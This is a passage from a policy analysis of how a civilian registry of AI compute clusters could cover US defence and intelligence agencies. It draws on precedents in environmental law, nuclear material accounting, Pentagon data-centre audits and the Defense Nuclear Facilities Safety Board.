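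Ohio's other argument relied on the sections on federal facilities. The hazardous-waste section then listed permits, reporting, injunctions and the sanctions courts use to enforce injunctions. All of these either check compliance or compel it in future, and Souter took the lack of any penalty for past conduct as strong evidence that Congress had not intended one. The clean-water section was harder for him to explain, because it mentioned civil penalties "arising under Federal law", which makes little sense if Congress meant only coercive fines. He suggested that a drafter might have been mistaken or careless, and admitted that he had no satisfactory answer. Because a waiver has to be unequivocal, the doubt favoured the government.

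Ohio also warned that federal plants would not obey the law without the threat of punitive fines. Souter thought this too pessimistic, since coercive fines can cost just as much once they start to run. His reply is weaker for a registry than for a polluting plant, because a court can order an agency to clean up a site it has neglected for years, but no order could make the registry's data fully reliable for the years when a cluster was hidden. Under a law that allowed only coercive fines, an agency that hid a cluster for three years and registered it just before a court would have ordered it to would pay nothing.

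#### What Congress changed in 1992

Congress responded with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which took effect on 6 October 1992. The Act added a sentence stating that the requirements binding federal agencies include administrative orders and all civil and administrative fines, "regardless of whether such penalties or fines are punitive or coercive in nature". The next sentence expressly waives the government's immunity from these orders and fines. Together, the two sentences resolve nearly every doubt Souter had raised.

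The Act also requires the EPA to take enforcement action against other federal agencies in the same way and in the same circumstances as against anyone else. An agency can confer with the head of the EPA before an order becomes final, and the two must record any settlement in a consent order. Federal employees do not personally pay civil fines for acts within their official duties, but unlike the agency itself, they can face criminal prosecution. Unless existing state law provides otherwise, a state must spend any fines it collects from the federal government on environmental projects or enforcement.

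Congress made some allowance for defence. The *Joint Explanatory Statement of the Committee of Conference* has separate headings for munitions, public vessels and mixed waste (hazardous waste that is also radioactive). For certain violations in storing mixed waste, the U.S. Code delays the new fines on federal agencies by three years. After that, the Energy Department keeps its immunity as long as it follows an approved plan and an order requiring it to comply with the plan. So even a law written to treat federal agencies like everyone else gave the weapons complex special terms for waste it could not quickly deal with. Drafters of a registry law would probably get similar requests, for example from an agency that wanted several years to count old machines.

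### How presidents have used the exemption

The president may exempt a waste facility of the executive branch from any of these requirements after finding that the exemption is in the "paramount interest of the United States". An exemption lasts up to a year, and the president can renew it only by making a new finding. Lack of money is not a valid reason for an exemption unless the president specifically asked Congress for the funds and Congress did not provide them. The Act also required the president to report each January on the previous year's exemptions and the reasons for them, but that duty lapsed in May 2000 under a law that ended many such reports.

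This wording does not require an emergency, so a president can find in an ordinary year that an exemption serves the paramount interest, and can repeat that finding every year.

#### Groom Lake

The best-known use concerns the Air Force's operating location near Groom Lake, Nevada, popularly called Area 51. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won’t review “state secrets” privilege in ‘Area 51’ case* (1998), the government repeatedly refused to acknowledge that the base existed, and former workers claimed that open burning of hazardous waste there had poisoned them. In 1994, workers and a worker's widow brought two lawsuits, one accusing the Air Force of breaking the rules on waste and the other accusing the EPA of failing to inspect the base and publish the results.

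The EPA, a civilian regulator, then inspected one of the most secret sites in the country. Its staff worked at the base between December 1994 and March 1995, and the Air Force handed over an inventory. According to Rymer, the EPA made its final report available to Nevada officials with the right clearances, and the two agencies signed an agreement on future compliance. All this happened before any president had exempted the base.

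This is the strongest evidence for the view that defence clusters can be registered like any others, but the inspection came only after the workers had sued. Because the report is classified, outsiders cannot tell what the inspectors found or whether the Air Force fixed any problems.

The harder question was whether to publish the data. Sheila Widnall, the Air Force secretary, argued that an adversary could identify military operations and capabilities from data on air, water and soil. The judge in the EPA case, Philip Pro, found that the Act had no exception for classified information. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lawsuits Allege Environmental Crimes at Secret Air Base* reported that he ordered the government to hand over the environmental data by 2 October 1995 or get an exemption from President Clinton.

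Clinton signed an exemption on 29 September. The exemption, published in the Federal Register as *Presidential Determination on Classified Information Concerning the Air Force's Operating Location* (1995), covers only provisions that would require the disclosure of classified information to unauthorised people. Every other legal requirement stayed in force, so the Air Force still had to follow the waste rules and the EPA could still inspect. President Carter had gone further in 1980, when he exempted Fort Allen completely from this Act and other environmental laws.

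The Groom Lake wording would be a good starting point for a registry. An agency would still have to file its entry and admit inspectors, but the exemption would keep the entry out of any public version. A registry that published nothing about individual clusters would hardly need the exemption.

The workers who sued the Air Force lost. Widnall invoked the state secrets privilege, under which the government can withhold evidence from a court if disclosure would expose military secrets. Without that evidence, the workers could not prove that there had ever been hazardous waste at the base. On appeal they argued that Congress had replaced the privilege with the exemption that only the president can grant. Rymer rejected this, because the exemption excuses a facility from regulation, while the privilege only keeps evidence out of a lawsuit. Rymer also accepted that the government may withhold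 harmless-looking details if an adversary could combine them into a fuller picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 1998.

If the same thing happened with a registry, citizens and campaigners could not enforce an agency's duty to register a secret cluster. Enforcement would depend almost entirely on the registry body's own inspectors, and the Groom Lake inspection suggests that a regulator may need outside pressure before it sends them.

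Presidents renewed the exemption for years. In *Message to the Congress on the United States Air Force Operating Location*, Bush (2003) notified Congress in January 2003 of an exemption he had signed the previous September, although the statutory duty to report had lapsed. A determination from later in 2003, printed by the White House, repeats the narrow wording of 1995. The one-year limit made each president renew the decision openly, but it did not make the exemption temporary.

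#### The 2026 exemption for jet training

More recently, *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations* (Trump, 2026) used the equivalent power in the Clean Water Act to exempt jet fighter training in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada from federal, state and local water pollution requirements for a year from 20 April 2026. Only two sections of the Act still apply to the training. The exemption covers both permits and regulators' authority to enforce them, so it is much broader than the Groom Lake exemption, which covered only disclosure.

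The determination refers to a lawsuit by the Oregon Natural Desert Association over aspects of the training, which has been in federal court since 2023. It also states that nothing in it implies that the Air Force needed water permits in the first place. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the decision as removing "unnecessary obstacles that hinder critical military training". The fact sheet mentions no emergency, and it is hard to describe routine training over three states as an emergency.

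Supporters of a single rule can still point out that the exemption is public, names the activity and ends on a fixed date. But the case counts against their claim that presidents would save a waiver for true emergencies. Both this exemption and the one for Groom Lake came after lawsuits against the government, which suggests that presidents have used the power at least partly to end or pre-empt legal trouble. If a registry law copied the "paramount interest" wording, an agency that disliked an inspection could ask the president for a similar exemption. Congress could reduce the risk by allowing exemptions from publication only, or by permanently requiring a report on each exemption.

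### Whether one federal agency can fine another

The president can formally intervene by granting an exemption. Government lawyers have also had to decide what a civilian agency can do when the president has not intervened, in disputes involving the Air Force and the Defense Department.

#### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Air Force

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the civilian body that licenses nuclear facilities and materials in the United States. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the "persons" it may regulate include government agencies. Its authority does not cover nuclear weapons, because the president can authorise the Defense Department to make or acquire them, and reactors for military purposes, without a licence. Other nuclear material held by the military can be licensed, and the NRC can then inspect, investigate possible violations, and suspend or revoke the licence.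 When the dispute with the Air Force arose, it could also fine a licensee up to $100,000 for each violation, counting each day of a continuing violation separately.

In 1986 radioactive material spilled from a barrel in storage at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. The NRC alleged that Air Force staff had failed to report the spill adequately, and in June 1988 it proposed a fine of $102,500. The Air Force disputed the facts, mainly whether, and to what extent, its staff had deliberately failed to report. The NRC had all the powers it needed over the base, but it still relied on staff there to report problems. A registry body with the power to inspect would likewise rely on what agencies reported until its first visit.

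The Air Force also argued that the Constitution barred the fine. Because both agencies belong to the executive branch, it said, the NRC could not issue a final order until the president had settled the disagreement. The NRC suspended its order while the Justice Department considered this argument. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1989) agreed that the president must have the opportunity to review such a dispute, but found no rule requiring him to do so. The Air Force had known about the proposed fine for a year and could have taken it to him at any time, so the NRC could issue the order unless he chose to intervene.

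The NRC could fine the Air Force, but the attorney general would decide whether the Air Force had to pay, and the president could settle any remaining disagreement. Under the Atomic Energy Act, only the attorney general can sue to collect an unpaid fine, and the attorney general can also reduce or cancel it. In 1980 the NRC asked for the power to collect its own fines, and Congress refused. Federal courts decide only real disputes between separate parties, and Justice Department lawyers have long held that a lawsuit between two executive agencies does not usually qualify, because the government would in effect be suing itself.

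The opinion does not settle whether a president could overrule an independent registry commission as easily as he could overrule BIS. The president can remove the NRC's commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the department did not decide how much control he has over the orders of such a body.

#### The 1997 opinion on the Clean Air Act

Eight years later the EPA and the Defense Department asked the same office to settle whether the EPA could fine federal agencies under the Clean Air Act. The Act allows penalties of up to $25,000 a day after a hearing, and on-the-spot citations of up to $5,000 a day for minor violations. The EPA pointed out that the Act applies the fines to any "person" and defines the term to include federal agencies. The Defense Department replied that a general definition was not explicit enough to let one agency punish another.

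The Justice Department's *Administrative Assessment of Civil Penalties Against Federal Agencies* (1997) accepted the Defense Department's test, under which one agency can fine another only if Congress has clearly given it that power, but decided for the EPA. The department's lawyers required a clear statement because such fines raise constitutional questions about the president's authority and the role of the courts. In 1994 they had applied the same test to the Fair Housing Act, which had no such statement, and concluded that the housing department could not bring enforcement proceedings against other agencies under it.

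They found the clear statement in the history of the Clean Air Act. In 1959 Congress only asked federal agencies to cooperate with pollution control officials. In 1970 it required them to comply with the same pollution rules as everyone else, but didn't give the EPA power to enforce those rules against them. In 1977 it added federal agencies to the definition of "person", and the House committee explained that the change was meant to let the EPA use its enforcement powers against any federal violator. Congress took 18 years to move from a request to an enforceable duty, and a cautious registry law might well stop at the intermediate stage, a duty without enforcement.

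Under the opinion, the president kept the final decision, as under the 1989 one. An agency facing a fine can have a hearing, consult the head of the EPA and take the dispute to the president, who can tell the EPA to withdraw or change its order. The Defense Department objected that the Clean Air Act bars courts from reviewing the amount of a fine once the attorney general sues to collect it. The lawyers answered that this restricts only the courts, so the attorney general and the president can still settle the matter. In 2000 the Justice Department considered similar arguments about underground storage tanks, also at the Defense Department's request, and again concluded that the EPA could fine federal agencies.

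#### What this means for a registry law

The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would almost certainly have failed the clear-statement test if BIS had tried to apply it to a military agency. The draft does not mention federal agencies, and adding them would not have been enough, because the test requires evidence of what Congress intended. Congress would have to include federal agencies in the registration requirement, as it included them in air pollution rules in 1977. To let states fine those agencies, it would also have to waive immunity expressly, as it did for hazardous waste in 1992.

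A law drafted in this way would give a civilian registry body the authority to require entries from the armed forces, inspect their data centres and fine an agency, out of its own budget, for leaving out a cluster. The Air Force or the defence secretary could not override the body, but the president could, because the president keeps the power to review its orders even if the statute contains no exemption clause.

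A president who favoured registration could achieve some of it without Congress by ordering agencies to file entries with the registry body. The order would bind the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies immediately, and the clear-statement test would not apply because the president would be directing his own subordinates. But a president could revoke the order at any time, as happened to Executive Order 14110 less than 15 months after it was signed.

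## The view that defence agencies should keep their own account and report a total

The registry body could complete a national count without authority over defence clusters if the defence side gave it their total chip count. Under this compromise, defence and intelligence agencies list their clusters in a defence account, which stays on the defence side. Once a quarter or once a year, an official there adds up the chips and sends the registry body the total. The registry body does not learn where any cluster is, which agency uses it or what it computes. A 2026 data-centre bill in the US Senate contains a similar scheme.

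### What the total adds to the national count

Most objections to registering defence clusters do not apply if the agencies report only a total. An adversary could not use a total to locate a target, and reporting one does not place a civilian official above a commander. The registry body needs only the power to require a report. The agencies also give up little secrecy, because a foreign analyst could often estimate the total anyway.

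Suppose that suppliers have delivered 1,000,000 AI chips to customers in a country and that owners have since scrapped 30,000, which leaves 970,000. Civilian operators report 830,000, and the defence account shows 110,000:

970,000 − 830,000 − 110,000 = 30,000 unexplained

30,000 ÷ 970,000 ≈ 3.1%

Without the defence figure, the calculation stops earlier:

970,000 − 830,000 = 140,000 unexplained

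140,000 ÷ 970,000 ≈ 14.4%

A gap of 30,000 chips still matters, because they would make a cluster of about 42 MW if they were all in one place. But much of the gap is probably warehouse stock and small clusters, which officials can trace. With a gap of 140,000, officials would not know where to start looking, because they could not tell diverted chips from lawfully secret ones.

The total becomes more useful when agencies report it regularly. If the number of unaccounted-for chips grows from 30,000 to 60,000 between two reports, something has changed, even if officials never fully explained the original 30,000. Without a defence figure, the same increase could mean that the army had bought more chips.

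If defence agencies report too few chips, the gap widens and somebody will ask about the missing ones, but reporting too many can hide a real diversion. In the example, the gap would close if agencies reported 30,000 chips they do not have. Double counting can also hide a diversion. If a cloud company included 20,000 chips from its classified region in its civilian return, and the agency renting them included them in the defence account, the gap would wrongly fall to 10,000. The rules therefore have to specify who reports a rented chip.

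### The shared database for nuclear material

The United States already keeps accounts of this kind for plutonium, enriched uranium and some other nuclear material in the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, which has processed reports since 1965. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Regulatory Improvements to the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System* (2008), the organisations that hold the material enter the data. These are companies and institutions licensed by the NRC or a state, and the contractors that run Energy Department sites.

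The NRC and the Energy Department jointly fund the database, and a contractor runs it for the department. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, manages it. The civilian regulator therefore relies on records that the weapons side keeps, even for civilian holders. A defence account would be narrower, covering only the defence side's own machines.

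Both parties to a transfer of one gram or more of plutonium or enriched uranium must report it, the sender by the end of the next working day and the receiver within ten days. The database uses these reports to calculate how much each site should have. For example, a laboratory might start the year with 500 grams, receive 40, send away 15 and record a loss of 1 gram through radioactive decay:

500 + 40 − 15 − 1 = 524 grams

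If the laboratory's annual report shows 520 grams, somebody has to explain the 4-gram difference. Since 2009, a licensee has had 30 days to resolve a discrepancy after the NRC points it out. NNSA's *NMMSS News* (2016) describes the last step, in which staff compare the two sets of figures and correct either the site's books or the database.

Few people outside the government see the results. According to an archived Department of Energy page from about 2008, the system produced up to 1,000 reports a month, mainly for government offices and the facilities. The United States also uses the data to report to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

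#### Where the nuclear accounts went wrong

The database has had serious errors, mostly about material that the Energy Department had lent or leased to outside institutions. By September 2000, more than 300 facilities outside the department held such material. In 2001 the department's Inspector General found that the department could not fully account for it. The department's records still listed substantial amounts at two licensed facilities that no longer existed.

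The NRC traced many of the errors to a reporting threshold. Only licensees authorised to hold more than 350 grams had to report their stock every year. Smaller holders rarely shipped anything, and some forgot that the system existed or went decades without updating their figures. In 2003 the NRC asked every account holder for new figures and sent staff to check some of them against the material on site. It then lowered the threshold to one gram, which brought in about 200 more licensees. A defence account with a high threshold could have the same problem if agencies stopped tracking the clusters below it.

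A rule on resolving discrepancies also depends on how officials apply it. According to Government Executive's *IG* (2009), which reports on a follow-up audit, several institutions told the Energy Department in 2004 that they held less material than its records showed, and officials wrote off significant quantities without investigating. The audit found that material was unaccounted for at 15 locations. A compute registry could have the same problem, because a write-off makes the books balance whether the missing items were lost, stolen or never there. The Energy Department has also declared an inventory difference for its own plutonium.

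Later evidence is more favourable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested how the database tracks "obligation exchanges", in which two holders swap the conditions that a foreign supplier attached to their material without moving the material. The auditors generally found the procedures reliable but identified two problems. The exchanges that the database had to record included some by contractors at weapons sites, so military work does not by itself make accurate shared records impossible.

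### The split management of radio spectrum

The government divides responsibility for radio frequencies according to who uses them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), an independent agency, regulates all non-federal use, including by companies and local governments, and its licence records are largely public. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is the only agency that can authorise federal use, including by the armed forces, and it does not publish its master file of federal frequencies.

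NTIA belongs to the Commerce Department, so the armed forces need a civilian office's permission to transmit. That is more authority than a defence account would give any civilian body. A variation on the compromise could similarly have a small civilian office with cleared staff (officials vetted and authorised to see classified information) keep the account instead of the Defense Department. If that office sat in Commerce alongside BIS, one department could hold both the defence and company counts while keeping the detailed defence entries from the staff who handle company returns.

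Agencies have a reason to register their frequencies, because a transmitter that nobody knows about gets no protection from interference. Registering a cluster brings its operator no comparable benefit. Supporters of a defence account would need some other incentive for agencies, most obviously money.

The FCC and NTIA settle conflicts by negotiation. NTIA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2022) refers to a legal duty for the heads of both agencies to meet at least twice a year for joint planning. The agencies also agreed to share information early, develop a process for taking disputes to their leaders, and review the agreement every four years.

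They updated it after a run of public disputes. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, describes clashes over whether new commercial uses would interfere with weather satellites, the Global Positioning System and navigation equipment on airliners. Fierce Network, a telecoms news site, lists the frequency bands involved, including one that the company Ligado wanted to use. Because the two sides were competing for a scarce resource, one side's gain could be the other's loss. A compute registry does not allocate chips, so its disputes would probably be narrower, such as which side should count a cluster that serves both civilian and defence customers.

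### Military satellites in the United Nations register

The Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space, in force since 1976, has no exemption for military satellites. Each state that has joined it keeps its own registry and sends the UN Secretary-General an entry for every object on it, which goes into a public UN register. The entry lists the launching state, a designator or registration number, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's "general function".

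States give little information in the last field for military satellites. Russia has described many of its military satellites as intended for tasks on behalf of its defence ministry. The United States has used a stock phrase about practical applications of space technology, such as weather or communications, which could describe almost any satellite. The treaty sets no deadline beyond "as soon as practicable", and the Secretary-General has no power to inspect a satellite or demand a better description. If two states launch an object together, they decide which of them registers it.

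The satellite register shows that governments will list secret equipment if they can keep its purpose vague. It is a weaker precedent for trusting what they list, because other countries can check much of it. Radar and telescopes can track most satellites, so leaving one out would achieve little and might be embarrassing, whereas nobody can count the chips in a cluster from outside the building.

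A defence account would also disclose less than a satellite's entry, which gives the satellite's orbit but conceals what it does. The account would give only a total and conceal each cluster's location and purpose, so outsiders would have less to compare it with.

### How accurately the Pentagon has counted its data centres

The main weakness of this compromise is that the total can be no more accurate than the account behind it. The Pentagon has kept something close to a defence account before. In 2010 the White House budget office told federal agencies to submit inventories of their data centres and to close 40% of them by the end of the 2015 fiscal year. Pentagon staff compiled a list, a civilian office received the figures, and auditors published totals for each service. The list counted rooms, not chips, and was meant to save money, but compiling it raised many of the same practical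 problems.

The fullest evidence is in the Department of Defense Inspector General's *DoD's Efforts to Consolidate Data Centers Need Improvement* (2016). The Pentagon reported 772 data centres in the 2010 fiscal year and 3,115 by the end of the 2015 fiscal year, including 568 that it had already closed. Three months later the figure was 3,345. Part of the increase came from a new definition. Until 2012, a data centre was a room of more than 500 square feet that met a reliability standard. The budget office then widened the definition to any closet, room, floor or building that housed systems for storing and managing data. The services kept finding more data centres for years.

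The auditors compared the inventory with what they found at 119 centres and with what the owners told them. They found inaccurate entries for 68, or 57%.

| Service or agency | Centres reviewed | Centres with inaccurate entries |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 42 | 24 |
| Marine Corps | 33 | 19 |
| Navy | 40 | 23 |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 119 | 68 |

The auditors did not choose the centres by statistical sampling, so the 57% cannot be generalised to the whole department. It also includes mistakes that would not affect a count of chips, such as wrong staff numbers and closure dates. But the auditors left out the Air Force because one of its officials admitted that it had severely underreported its centres. The Air Force listed 563 centres on 28 May 2015 and 1,088 on 30 September.

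Other errors were overcounts. A Navy command in California had reported 565 operating systems and 565 virtual ones, but the owner could show evidence of only 20 operating systems and one virtual one. In a chip count, such an error would conceal a diversion.

The Defense Information Systems Agency, which provides networks and computing for the department, had left out sites in Pennsylvania and Illinois. One had 29 servers and the other 70 physical servers. The agency's chief information officer argued that they were operational units with cybersecurity missions and did not count as data centres. The inspector general replied that the definition does not depend on a site's mission. An intelligence agency could easily make the same argument about a cluster, and if defence agencies kept their own account, no outsider would be there to disagree.

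Nobody had checked the entries. The Pentagon's chief information officer relied on his counterparts in the services, who relied on the people running each site. From 30 April 2015, the department treated the data as valid and used them in its reports to Congress and the budget office.

#### How the count changed after 2016

In 2019 the budget office narrowed its definition and told agencies to stop reporting spaces not designed as data centres. GAO's *Data Center Optimization* found that the 24 participating agencies had dropped about 4,500 centres from the list by August 2020, including 842 that they planned to keep running. Thirteen of the 842 were larger than 5,000 square feet, and two of those belonged to the Defense Department. GAO warned that agencies could lose track of security weaknesses at the unreported sites and recommended that agencies keep listing these sites, but the budget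 office did not act on the recommendation.

The Pentagon reported 691 open centres at the start of the 2020 fiscal year and 638 two years later. Much of the fall from the 2015 figures probably reflects the narrower definition. GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2023) judged the inventories reliable enough for tracking closures, but its auditors compared the agencies' figures with other figures the agencies had supplied and did not visit any sites to confirm the totals. The programme's legal authority lapsed on 1 October 2022, and its 24 agencies never included the CIA.

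The Pentagon's other records have similar faults. The Department of Defense Inspector General checked 31 systems in the Pentagon's register of IT systems, again not a statistical sample, and found incomplete or inaccurate data on 19. Four of the 31 wrongly carried the label "national security system", which takes a system out of civilian supervision. In 2026 GAO found 17 leases missing from the Pentagon's inventory of rented office space around Washington, about 20% of the total. The military departments had signed those leases themselves. A branch that rents chips from a cloud company could leave them out of a central account in the same way.

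According to The Washington Times (2026), the Pentagon's research office estimates that it knows about only 70% to 80% of what the services are developing in fields that include AI and advanced computing. That estimate covers projects and not hardware, but it gives a sense of how much a central office can miss. If the 110,000 chips in the worked example were only 80% of the real number, the correct figure would be:

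110,000 ÷ 0.8 = 137,500

The 27,500 missing chips would then make up nearly all of the 30,000 that officials were trying to explain, and the officials would be investigating smuggling that had not happened.

AI clusters should be easier to account for than server closets, because there would be far fewer of them and each would involve a large contract. The Pentagon also wants to buy more centrally. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports a request of $29.5 billion for the 2027 fiscal year to build secure, government-owned data centres and fill them with chips. Budget documents describe a move away from "funding scattered clusters". If Congress provides the money, one programme office could count the new machines as they arrive, but someone would still have to find the scattered clusters.

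### Ways to check a defence account

Supporters respond to these findings by proposing to add auditors who already have access to defence sites. Inspectors general are the easiest choice because they work inside the department, so no new civilian body has to enter a secret site. The 2016 audit is good evidence for this approach, since the Pentagon's own inspector general found and published the errors. But the audit took from March 2015 to January 2016, which is too slow to verify a quarterly total. Inspectors general can also only recommend changes, and the president can remove them.

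Auditors from outside the department would be more independent. GAO works for Congress and could send cleared staff to count machines, which its data-centre reviews did not do. The auditors could send the registry body a short statement that they had checked the total, with an estimate of the error, and would not need to share their working papers.

Spot checks can make false entries risky without a visit to every site. Suppose the account lists 50 clusters, five entries are seriously wrong, and inspectors visit ten clusters at random. The probability that they miss all five is:

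(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.31

They would therefore find at least one bad entry about 69% of the time. If only one entry were wrong, the chance would fall to 20%, so spot checks are better at exposing careless bookkeeping than at catching a single hidden cluster.

Inspectors who choose sites only from the account cannot find a cluster that is missing from it. They would also have to start from outside evidence, such as suppliers' sales records, cloud contracts and electricity bills, and look for the matching entries in the account. The nuclear database gets a similar check because both the sender and the receiver report each transfer. Chip suppliers could report their defence sales to the cleared auditors, who would compare them with the agencies' declarations.

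Control over spending may work better than audits. On 18 August 2015 the Air Force told data-centre owners to register within 60 days or risk losing future funding, and its count of data centres nearly doubled between late May and the end of September. The inspector general did not attribute the increase to the threat, but the timing suggests it may have contributed. The Navy stopped its units from starting data-centre purchases until its chief information officer had verified their entries. A similar rule for AI chips and cloud contracts would give each branch a reason to keep its entries up to date, without requiring the registry body to give the armed forces orders.

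An estimate of the remaining error would also help the registry body interpret the total. If auditors found the figure of 110,000 accurate to within 5%, the true number would lie between 104,500 and 115,500, and the unexplained remainder between 24,500 and 35,500. If the remainder were instead 60,000, errors in the defence account could not explain it, and officials could treat it as a reason to search for missing chips.

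## The view that an independent board should inspect and advise without giving orders

Inspectors general and GAO check the Pentagon's records through occasional audits, but a defence account would change whenever an agency bought or rented chips. A permanent board of outside experts could check it year-round. On this view, the board's members and staff would hold security clearances, visit defence clusters, read the agencies' records and publish their advice, which the defence minister could reject. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises the US energy secretary, has overseen the country's nuclear weapons plants in roughly this way since 1988.

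### Why advice might be enough

An advisory board gives no orders, so a commander still has only one superior. Ministers also keep every decision, but a minister who rejects advice from recognised experts must sign a written refusal, which members of Congress can read alongside the advice. Because the experts hold clearances, an agency cannot dismiss their criticism by claiming that they have not seen the secret evidence.

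Operators may also speak more freely to an inspector who cannot fine them. The Air Force spent at least a year contesting its fine over the Wright-Patterson spill, and it would have had no fine to contest if the inspector could only advise.

The best example of a board changing an agency's plans comes from Hanford, a nuclear site in Washington state. According to Malone's *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*, whistleblowers warned that the design of a waste-treatment plant there was unsafe, and the Safety Board's technical staff confirmed the warnings. Congress held hearings, and the Board's intervention in 2010 and 2011 led to design changes. Nathan Anderson, a GAO director, told Malone that the Board "operates with the power of persuasion".

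The Board had a good deal of help in making its case at Hanford. The whistleblowers raised the warnings and Congress publicized them. The Justice Department later accused the contractors of illegal lobbying and of using defective equipment. They denied the accusations and settled for $125 million in 2016. The Board established that the warnings were right, which an outsider without engineers and access could hardly have done.

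The Board has also shown that outsiders can publish useful criticism of a secret plant that readers can follow, without revealing anything about how a warhead works. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) describes the Board's October 2025 review of Los Alamos National Laboratory's plutonium facility, which makes the cores of nuclear weapons. The Board concluded that the Energy Department was putting new production capability ahead of safety repairs, and that parts of the safety case relied on assumptions nobody could verify.

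### How the Safety Board works

Congress created the Board in September 1988, after nuclear accidents elsewhere had weakened public trust in the Energy Department's supervision of its own plants. The president appoints its five members from civilian life, with the Senate's consent. Under the U.S. Code, they must be respected experts in nuclear safety, no more than three may belong to one party, and none may work for the Energy Department or have significant financial ties to it. The Board needs a quorum of three members to make formal decisions.

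About 110 staff do most of the Board's work, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). They oversee roughly 100 facilities at ten sites, five of which have resident inspectors who watch operations every day. The inspectors write weekly reports, engineers write monthly ones on the other five sites, and the Board publishes both. It also takes safety complaints from workers and the public. The Energy Department sends it more than 3,000 documents a year, according to Sosson's *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026).

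Congress limited the Board's remit to plants that the energy secretary controls and operates for national security, and to certain stores of nuclear waste. The law excludes the Navy's reactor programme, the transport of nuclear explosives and the safety of the weapons themselves, although the Board may see any weapons information that it needs for its other work. So the Board can examine how workers take a warhead apart at the Pantex Plant in Texas, but it has no say over the warhead's design.

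Within that remit, the secretary must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information the Board considers necessary.

The Board cannot write safety rules, license a plant, fine a contractor or shut down an operation. The energy secretary both operates and regulates the weapons plants, so the arrangement is still self-regulation with an outside adviser. Congress has considered external regulation, and a 1997 law ordered the Board to report on its own role if the Energy Department moved to it.

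#### From recommendation to reply

The Board's main tool is a formal recommendation to the energy secretary. Before issuing one, it must consider whether the remedy is technically and economically feasible. It then publishes the recommendation in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and the public has 30 days to comment under the U.S. Code.

According to DNFSB's *About Board Recommendations*, the secretary must reply within 45 days of publication and may accept or reject the recommendation in whole or in part. The secretary also publishes the reply, which opens another 30 days of comment, and the Board can hold hearings on it. If the secretary accepts the recommendation, a plan to carry it out is due within 90 days, and the law sets a one-year target for completing the plan.

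If the secretary rejects a recommendation, the Board can stand by it or revise it. The U.S. Code (2016) then gives the secretary 30 days to make a final decision. The secretary can still refuse without penalty, but must publish the decision with reasons and send both to the armed services, appropriations and energy committees in each house of Congress.

DNFSB has published a dated record of Recommendation 1991-1, which went through the whole process:

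| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 March 1991 | The Board delivers the recommendation to the Energy Department |
| 13 March 1991 | The Federal Register prints it |
| 12 April 1991 | Public comment closes |
| 13 May 1991 | The department's reply is due, and arrives |
| 17 May 1991 | The Federal Register prints the reply |
| 17 June 1991 | Public comment on the reply closes |
| 15 August 1991 | The department's plan is due |
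| 16 August 1991 | The plan arrives |
| 27 October 1992 | The recommendation closes |

The process took just under 20 months. The department evidently had more than the usual 45 days to reply, since the reply was due 61 days after publication. Its plan came one day late. Closure suggests the Board was satisfied, but the record contains only dates and does not show whether any plant became safer.

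Later recommendations have gone less smoothly. The secretary accepted Recommendation 2020-1, on the department's nuclear safety requirements, in 2021, but parts of the plan to carry it out were still unfinished in July 2026. The department rejected Recommendation 2019-2, on the safety of its tritium plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The Board responded in October 2023 by requiring an annual report and briefing on improvements there, and the department missed the April 2026 deadline.

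Allison Bawden, another GAO director, told Malone that a secretary may turn down a recommendation for many reasons, including cost. This compromise would likewise let a defence minister reject a recommendation to correct the count of chips and publish the refusal.

### The 2018 order and the response of Congress

The Board can only advise on what its staff have seen, so its ability to persuade depends on access. In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which replaced its rules for dealing with the Board. Defense Daily reported that the order sharply limited the Board's access to the department's contractors. The Board questioned department officials about the order at a public hearing.

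The dispute was over who decides what the Board may see. Under the earlier wording of the U.S. Code, the secretary could withhold information only from a person who lacked a security clearance or did not need the information for their duties. In its 2018 order, the department claimed a wider power. The Board wrote to the energy secretary on 29 April 2026 that the department had asserted that it could judge for itself whether a request fell within the Board's jurisdiction, and could hold back drafts and other material on decisions it had not yet made (DNFSB, 2026).

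Congress sided with the Board in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, which became law on 20 December 2019. The act narrowed the secretary's power to refuse access to the Board's staff. It also barred the Board from publishing legally protected deliberative material, which confirmed that the Board was entitled to see it. The amended law requires the Board to send Congress a list of refused requests every six months.

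GAO examined the dispute in October 2020 and found that the two agencies had not worked out their roles effectively. It also found that the law had not restricted the Board's access to drafts even before the amendment. The department issued a revised order, and in February 2022 the two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding on access, as Congress had directed.

A supporter can fairly count this as a success, since Congress corrected the problem within about 19 months. But the Board could not enforce its right of access by itself, and it had to rely on enough legislators caring about a technical dispute. The same act also changed the rules on members' terms, which made the Board's next problem worse.

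### How the Board came down to one member

The Board first lost its quorum in October 2023, under President Biden, and regained it in July 2024. It lost its quorum again on 31 January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired, leaving two members, Thomas Summers and Patricia Lee. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that Summers's term ended on 18 October 2025. Lee, whose term runs to October 2027, became acting chair and the only member.

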